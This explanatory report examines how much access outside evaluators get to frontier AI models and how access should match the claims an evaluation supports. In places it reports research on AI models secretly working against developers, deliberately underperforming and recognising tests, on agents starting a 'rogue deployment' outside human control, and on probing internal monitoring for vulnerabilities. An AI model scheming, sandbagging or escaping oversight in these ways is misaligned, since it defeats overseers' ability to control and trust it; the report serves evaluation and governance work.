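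OpenAI used outsiders differently for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. It had fine-tuned the models to test how much harm a criminal could do with them, and few outside groups had the resources to repeat that work, so it asked reviewers to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its final procedure in response. This approach makes good use of a small group's time, but reviewers who work from the developer's results can easily miss failures that the developer's tests didn't produce.

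In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. A rival has the skill and computing power for difficult tests and doesn't need the developer's business. But the two companies compete for customers, and each may be lenient toward a company that is testing it in return.

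Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got four, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

The table lists some of the access that developers have given for particular models.

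| Developer | Evaluator | Model | What the evaluator received |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several organisations, 2025 | GPT-5 | Early versions, with fewer safeguards for some testers and the chain of thought for others |
| Anthropic | Several outside testers, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less with the model |
| Anthropic | METR, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, with and without redactions |
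| Anthropic | METR, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted sabotage report and other materials |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, 2026 | Their most capable internal models | The models, their raw chains of thought, and private information about their use and monitoring |
| OpenAI | SecureBio, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four business days before release |
| OpenAI | AISI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A pre-release version with the cyber classifiers off |
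| Anthropic | METR, 2026 | Several unreleased models | Test scores and other internal data, and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks |

### Reviews of a developer's private evidence

METR also checks Anthropic's arguments about the safety of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR (2026) also received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities.

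METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason it gave was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were poorly framed.

In February and March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

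The companies had no right to approve that report, although they could remove private information about themselves. Any of them could also have left the study without METR revealing it. If ten companies joined such a study and the three with the worst results left, readers would see only the seven better results and have no reason to suspect that any were missing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the study and which redactions it challenged.

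### Government institutes

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after their release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports. Its British counterpart, AISI, had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute. The government later renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

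By 2025 the two institutes were testing products and safeguards as well as models. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI had also given AISI helpful-only models and let it switch off particular safeguards, so that AISI could attack each layer of protection separately.

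Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. They don't need a developer's money, they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and a company may be more reluctant to refuse a government. But these advantages don't always get them deeper access. AISI could not read the full reasoning of some OpenAI models, while METR, a private evaluator with fewer than 50 full-time staff, got raw chains of thought from four developers.

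### Researchers without a contract

A researcher without a contract with a developer can download an open model and study its weights, but open models are weaker than the leading closed ones. To study a closed model, the researcher has to use the public product or API with its safeguards on. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass those safeguards, so a researcher who finds a serious weakness could lose their account or face a lawsuit.

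*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers offer legal and technical safe harbours to people who test their products in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. An independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers so that developers don't choose who evaluates them.

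Developers can object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by judging people on their conduct, including whether they reported the weakness and avoided harming anyone. There is a similar precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith research.

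A safe harbour would place little burden on developers and would protect people they might never have hired. It would not give those people a helpful-only model, an unreleased model or any internal documents, so it would mostly help them find weaknesses in products already on sale.

### From a proposal to the first embedded teams

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

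Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Another part of Accenture helps sell Anthropic's tools to companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

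On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and one page long. Its signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord does not specify what the evaluator may see or publish. A company could therefore keep this pledge without offering the employee-level access that Amodei and Altman had promised.

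Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over publication than their leaders' statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

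Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all its discussions accurately. It said evaluators it had worked with before could control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve the full text. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

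OpenAI's position had changed since 2025, when it published contract excerpts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect secrets and check facts. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential, so an evaluator who considered the terms too restrictive could not disclose them without permission.

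### The dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

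OpenAI disputed that account and said it was still committed to working with outside evaluators. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the three had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face breach. This makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's, since people who work closely with outsiders also have more opportunities to break rules on sharing information.

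Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. A rule against sharing secrets is reasonable, but an employee who is unsure what it covers may not mention a problem that an evaluator needs to know about. An agreement could reduce this risk by listing the subjects employees may discuss and by allowing private interviews, which METR proposed on 14 October.

### What METR got at Anthropic

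The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

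Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact confidential details.
- METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access on similar publishing terms.

SecureBio started in the first tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A new evaluator therefore has the least freedom to publish while it is still trying to win Anthropic's trust. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

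Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users or competitors, so the company would rather show it to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It also states that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large and probably doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but part of its business is promoting Anthropic's tools, which gives it a reason to avoid a report that would embarrass Anthropic.

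METR was already near the end of a separate assessment at Anthropic that had begun in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's evidence included informal staff polls on Slack, the messaging system Anthropic uses. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

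METR published this on 5 November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR evidently did have the right to publish unwelcome conclusions.

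METR's right to publish the evidence was much weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

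Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic withheld more than it needed to, because only Anthropic and METR have seen the full text. A government institute could check the redactions without making the details public.

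### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will study | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
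| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to find and fix problems during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

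Goodfire's project could let an outside organisation examine a closed model's internals, a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues had not found in any external evaluation by January. But ITPro reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the project looks more like contract research than an outside check on OpenAI. Goodfire does also plan to publish some of what it learns.

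Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms of access. Transluce will use some of its own tests and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Because refusals will be public, OpenAI has a reason to make only those it can defend.

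Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, however serious the findings. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee can act on a warning, but outsiders will not know it received one. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so this restriction withholds some of the evidence the public has most reason to want.

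Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, allow OpenAI to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Requiring confirmation helps keep rumours out of published findings, but it can also delay a true report from an employee who has no documents.

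Several researchers objected that this is not employee-level access, and Transluce agrees that its pilot isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, Head Topics' copy of NPR's story). Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved.

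OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Its agreements go beyond a few days with a model before release, and evaluators on a four-month project have time to follow up on surprises. But the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

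### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators because it wants the field to have stable funding, and it says payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators accept money, while others accept only free use of the models. Transluce will take no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and office space.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. METR acknowledges that this encourages a cordial relationship with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees.

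METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for the whole of 2024. More donations make it easier for an evaluator to refuse a developer's money, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and may soften its criticism to keep that access.

Pooled funding would help if the fund also chose the evaluators. If developers still chose who tested their models, evaluators would have almost the same reason to please them. California's governor signed two bills in September, one to create a framework for independent verification organisations and the other to create a register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom promotes such organisations, told CNBC that without government oversight they might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

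### How control over access shapes a finding

Limits on access can affect a report even when the investigators are free to criticise, as in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first planned for METR and Redwood Research to spend two days on site. They eventually spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A report written after the planned two days could have been fully independent and still based on incomplete evidence.

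METR and Redwood also had too much material to read in the time available. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. They praised the access they finally got and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had edited the report's tone and emphasis after OpenAI commented on it, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

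A developer can influence a finding at several points, and usually has a respectable reason for each form of control.

| What the developer controls | Its reason | How this can affect the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of evaluator and its staff | Expertise, security and conflicts of interest | It can avoid people who are likely to look in awkward places |
| Models, data and time | Trade secrets, customers' privacy, legal privilege and technical limits | The evidence may be outside the agreed scope |
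| Contact with employees | Keeping unrelated secrets from reaching rivals | Employees who know about a problem may stay silent |
| The published text | Factual accuracy, and details that could help criminals or competitors | Readers may lose the evidence or the finding itself |

Even mild limits can add up. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and there is an 80% chance that the developer picks an evaluator with the skill to find it. There is also an 80% chance that the agreed data contain signs of it, an 80% chance that an employee feels able to explain them, and an 80% chance that the finding survives the developer's review. If all four are necessary and independent, the chance that the public learns of the fault is:

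0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

These figures are invented, and in practice the four are probably linked. A developer can tighten all its controls at once to hide a fault, and will loosen them if it wants to find the fault. The evaluator may also leave out a request or a sentence that it expects the developer to refuse. Nobody outside would see that, because a list of refused requests doesn't include the ones the evaluator never made.

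Giving up one control therefore achieves less than it may seem to. An evaluator with full editorial freedom can't report on records it never received, and one with employee-level access may be unable to publish what it finds. A developer has good reasons to keep customers' data private and to check a report for trade secrets, but much less reason to decide alone which evaluator to appoint, whether a refusal is fair or how much of a report to redact. Someone outside the company could settle those questions without taking over its security.

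## How much access is enough for a given claim?

An evaluator who gets four days with a model instead of twenty can still publish a true finding by claiming less. If they looked for dangerous abilities and found none, they can truthfully report, "We found no dangerous ability in four days." The stronger claim that the model has no dangerous ability could still be false, so readers need to know how likely the search was to find such an ability if it existed. Questioning the model can do little to support a claim about the company, such as "The company is not deceiving us."

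Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. One team can only write prompts, and would find the ability half the time if it were there. Another can also fine-tune the model, and would find it 90% of the time. If neither team finds anything, the chance that the ability is there anyway is:

Prompts only: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

With fine-tuning: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

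Both teams can truthfully report that they found nothing, but the second report is much more reassuring. If the developer gave the teams a different model from the one it later releases, neither figure applies to the released model, and more time with the model they were given would not help.

Evaluators need to settle on a claim before they negotiate access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the EU and the United States, published guidance on automated tests of models in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim from the results. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, the stage at which evaluators can most easily go from reporting that they found no problem to claiming that none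 exists.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues link claims to access through their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought, token scores and filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
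| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
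| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. But they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

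AAL-3 requires much less trust, although Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, such as the United States and China each checking that the other is keeping to an AI safety agreement.

The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though it calls these estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from this advice.

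Each level combines depth, duration and breadth, so a single label can hide an uneven audit. METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. That may justify moderate assurance about acceleration, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a pathogen. A customer who saw only "AAL-2" could misread it, much as buyers misread the EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. Attaching a level to each finding would be safer than attaching one to the whole company.

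### Were the estimates right?

AAL-1 was feasible in January, as Brundage and colleagues wrote, but it has not become routine. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of "a few weeks".

METR's study of four companies' internal models in February and March provided parts of AAL-2 on time. The closest matches came later, with METR's work inside Anthropic from August and Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI, announced in November. Each of these projects concentrates on a limited set of questions, whereas an AAL-2 audit also examines the company's practices more broadly. The estimate was therefore a few months too optimistic about depth, and even more so about breadth.

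Early 2027 now looks too soon for AAL-3, which requires white-box access to every model and the ability to interview all relevant staff. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Apollo at OpenAI has that much access. Brundage and colleagues made the date conditional on large investments starting soon, so a delay would not show that AAL-3 is technically impossible. The public agreements include no hardware checks like those required for AAL-4.

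Some of the necessary tools have made progress. By January, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, had tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects the evaluator's questions, but an AAL-3 auditor would also need to look through the company's records. Developers may invest more in such tools as audits become legally required, which Illinois has scheduled for 2028.

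### What evaluators and developers ask for

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, sets no fixed levels of access. Charnock and colleagues quote its central condition on access as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest.

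The amount of access therefore depends on the claim. An evaluator who measures refusals may need only the product, while one who looks for hidden behaviour needs much more. Where relevant, the standard also recommends access to:

- the system prompt;
- information about the training process and data;
- the developer's earlier test results;
- known weaknesses of the system;
- fine-tuning, if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

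Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite the standard to support the principle that payment should not depend on the results.

AEF-1's requirement of "sufficient" access leaves room for disagreement. To meet it, SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, tests versions as close as possible to the ones the developer will deploy, with the same tools and reasoning settings. These tests suit claims about the product but not about the most the model can do. An evaluator can also adopt the standard without any developer agreeing to it, and adopting it did not get SecureBio more time with Astra.

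Developers have described their position through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments complement but do not replace a developer's own safety work. The Forum lists three purposes for these assessments, each of which needs different access.

Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, but checking the reasoning may require only documents. Outsiders can also test the developer's conclusions with their own methods, which usually requires more hands-on work with the model. Finally, they can supply expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biology.

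The Forum is right that outsiders cannot replace the developer's own testers, who know the system better and can test it throughout development. But outsiders who only confirm the developer's work may miss the same problems the developer missed. The Forum acknowledges that documents show how safeguards should work rather than how they perform under stress, and that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. It also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, though often only the developer's own tests show how far away a model is.

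### Four rules for setting access

Access can depend on how risky the model is, as in Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3. This directs scarce evaluators and money to the models that could do the most harm. But the developer has to estimate the risk before outsiders have tested the model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by judging risk from things they know in advance, such as the model's tools and the number of people who will use it. The level of risk also does not determine what kind of access the evaluator needs. For example, the weights of a very dangerous model would not help someone find out whether the company's managers ignored a warning.

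A second rule sets access by the claim the evaluation has to support. The evaluator then gets what the claim requires and does not have to guard unrelated secrets. If the developer withholds something, the evaluator can narrow the claim instead of abandoning the work. But a developer that wants to reveal little can ask for a very modest claim, such as one about the model's refusal rate, and advertise the result as proof of safety. Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide which claims the developer must support before release.

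Access parity gives external evaluators whatever access the developer's own testers had. This standard stays up to date without anyone revising a list of required access, and a developer cannot easily argue that a tool is impractical if its own staff have used it. The European Commission already has a similar right when it examines a general-purpose model. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this provision in the draft rules because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over the Commission's powers.

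Apollo Research and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, included parity among three recommendations in May 2026. They were writing about tests for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people may be unable to regain it:

1. Evaluators should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced mitigations, all relevant tools and intermediate activations.
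2. If the developer can turn down a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders should be able to do the same.
3. Outsiders should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

The exception is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It lets a developer offer, for instance, a secure interface instead of a copy of the weights.

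Parity works best when the developer tests thoroughly. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into text, and the tool's descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned it. Under parity, outsiders could check that figure with an equivalent tool. But if a careless developer had tried only a few hundred prompts, parity would give outsiders little more than the chance to do the same. The careful developer would have to share more than the careless one, which might discourage it from building better tools. Apollo and AVERI's first recommendation largely solves this problem because it sets a minimum level of access that does not depend on what the developer did.

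The fourth rule allows deeper access only after methods that need less access have failed. Annex VII of the AI Act requires notified bodies to follow this order. The Frontier Model Forum recommends something similar, advising that assessors get "only the minimum information necessary". This rule exposes the fewest secrets and suits questions that an ordinary test can answer. For example, an evaluator can check whether a bank's chatbot gives customers the right interest rate without access to the model's internals.

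Its weak point, as with Annex VII, is a hidden fault that leaves the lighter test looking satisfactory. The sequence also takes time. Suppose an evaluator spends 10 business days on each of three stages, and waits 5 days between stages for the developer to answer a request:

3 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 40 business days

The staged evaluation would take 40 business days, twice the 20 that the EU's code of practice gives as a guide. In 20 days, the evaluator would get only 5 days into the second stage. Agreeing in advance on which results trigger deeper access would remove most of the waiting.

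### From the claim to the access

No published standard specifies how much access each claim needs. The table is this report's own synthesis of the evidence. It lists the minimum access that could support each claim, but an evaluator with that access can still do the work badly.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product refused 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests | The public product, permission to send the requests, and a high enough limit on their number | Other wordings, later versions, and what the model knows |
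| The developer's published test result is correct | The same model version, prompts, settings and scoring rules | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The model's ability at a dangerous task is probably below a stated level | A helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, the best available scaffold, fine-tuning, and several weeks with enough computing power | Whether better elicitation would raise the result |
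| The model did not underperform on purpose | All of the above, plus activations, earlier versions from training, and information about how the developer trained the model | A great deal, because current methods miss some planted cases and accuse innocent models |
| An agent is safe enough in one deployment | The complete system as deployed, control of its tools, permissions and monitors, full transcripts, and enough runs | Other deployments, and this one after any significant change |
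| The company's account of its training is true | Training logs, samples of the data, records of computing use, and interviews with staff whom the evaluator chooses | Hidden training runs, unless the auditor can account for all the company's computing power |

The claims in these rows need different kinds of access, and a claim doesn't always need everything listed above it. The claim about an agent in one deployment needs access to the real setting but not to the weights. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes the same point, that tests should fit the system's purpose and users and reflect how people really use it. An evaluator checking a company's account of its training may hardly need to query the model.

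The claim about deliberate underperformance is the hardest to support. Even with the access listed in the table, an evaluator could justify only a weaker statement, such as "we found no sign of it, using methods that detect seven in ten planted cases". The evaluator could add the methods' false alarm rate, but the evidence would support little beyond that.

If the developer refuses some of the access listed for a claim, the evaluator should narrow the claim and report the refusal. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as established practice in financial auditing allows. This gives the developer a reason to explain a refusal, but an independent person would need to settle disputes over whether the explanation is adequate.

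### One agent, from first use to wide release

Suppose a company builds an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and arranges payments. The underlying model is a minor update, so its developer classes it as low-risk. The developer's own team tests the agent with a few hundred fake invoices but never fine-tunes the model or examines its activations. The company plans three stages:

- In the first, one customer uses the agent, and a clerk has to approve every payment. The evaluator has to show that the agent cannot send money without the clerk.
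- In the second, 500 customers use it, and it pays invoices under $1,000 by itself. The evaluator has to show that it pays fewer than one in 1,000 fraudulent invoices.
- In the third, anyone can buy it and add tools, including a code runner and open internet access. The evaluator has to show that it would give little help to someone breaking into a company's network.

The four rules lead to different access at each stage.

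| Stage | By the model's risk | By the claim | Parity | Lighter means first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | AL1, including a helpful-only model | Payment permissions, logs and a test account | A test account and fake invoices | Documents, then a test account |
| 500 customers | AL1 again, because the model is the same | Adds full transcripts, control of settings, and at least 3,000 fraudulent test invoices | The same as before | Transcripts, if the first tests leave doubts |
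| Wide release | AL1, unless someone reclassifies the model | Adds a helpful-only model, a strong scaffold and fine-tuning | The same, unless the developer's own tests go deeper | Fine-tuning, only if ordinary tests prove insufficient |

Setting access by the model's risk gives the evaluator too much access at first and too little later. The evaluator doesn't need a helpful-only model to check whether the payment system requires a clerk's approval. At wide release, the helpful-only model is useful, but AL1 leaves out the fine-tuning that might reveal a suppressed hacking ability. A rule based on the whole system's risk would do better because it would account for the new tools and the larger number of users.

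Giving external evaluators the same access as the developer's own team adds nothing as the agent spreads, because that team has not tested it more deeply. Apollo and AVERI's minimum level of access would provide the fine-tuning, if the developer accepted that minimum for tests of misuse as well as loss of control.

Starting with less access works well for the first two stages, because a wrong payment shows up in the accounts and the evaluator can then ask for the transcript. It works much less well for wide release. The agent may refuse every ordinary request for help with an attack, and the evaluator would then have no reason to ask for the access that could reveal what information the model contains.

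Setting access by the claim gives the most sensible results in this example, but only because the claims are fixed. A developer free to choose its claims might keep "the agent rarely pays fraudulent invoices" for the wide release, and the evaluator would need no additional access. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a claim about the agent's most dangerous abilities before customers can add a code runner. The developer could then start with the lighter tests for the payment claims and begin fine-tuning immediately for the hacking claim.

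The earlier findings also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them no longer holds. The result of the test with fraudulent invoices depends on the agent's tools staying the same. Once a customer connects the agent to another payment service, the result no longer covers that customer's system, even if the model has not changed.
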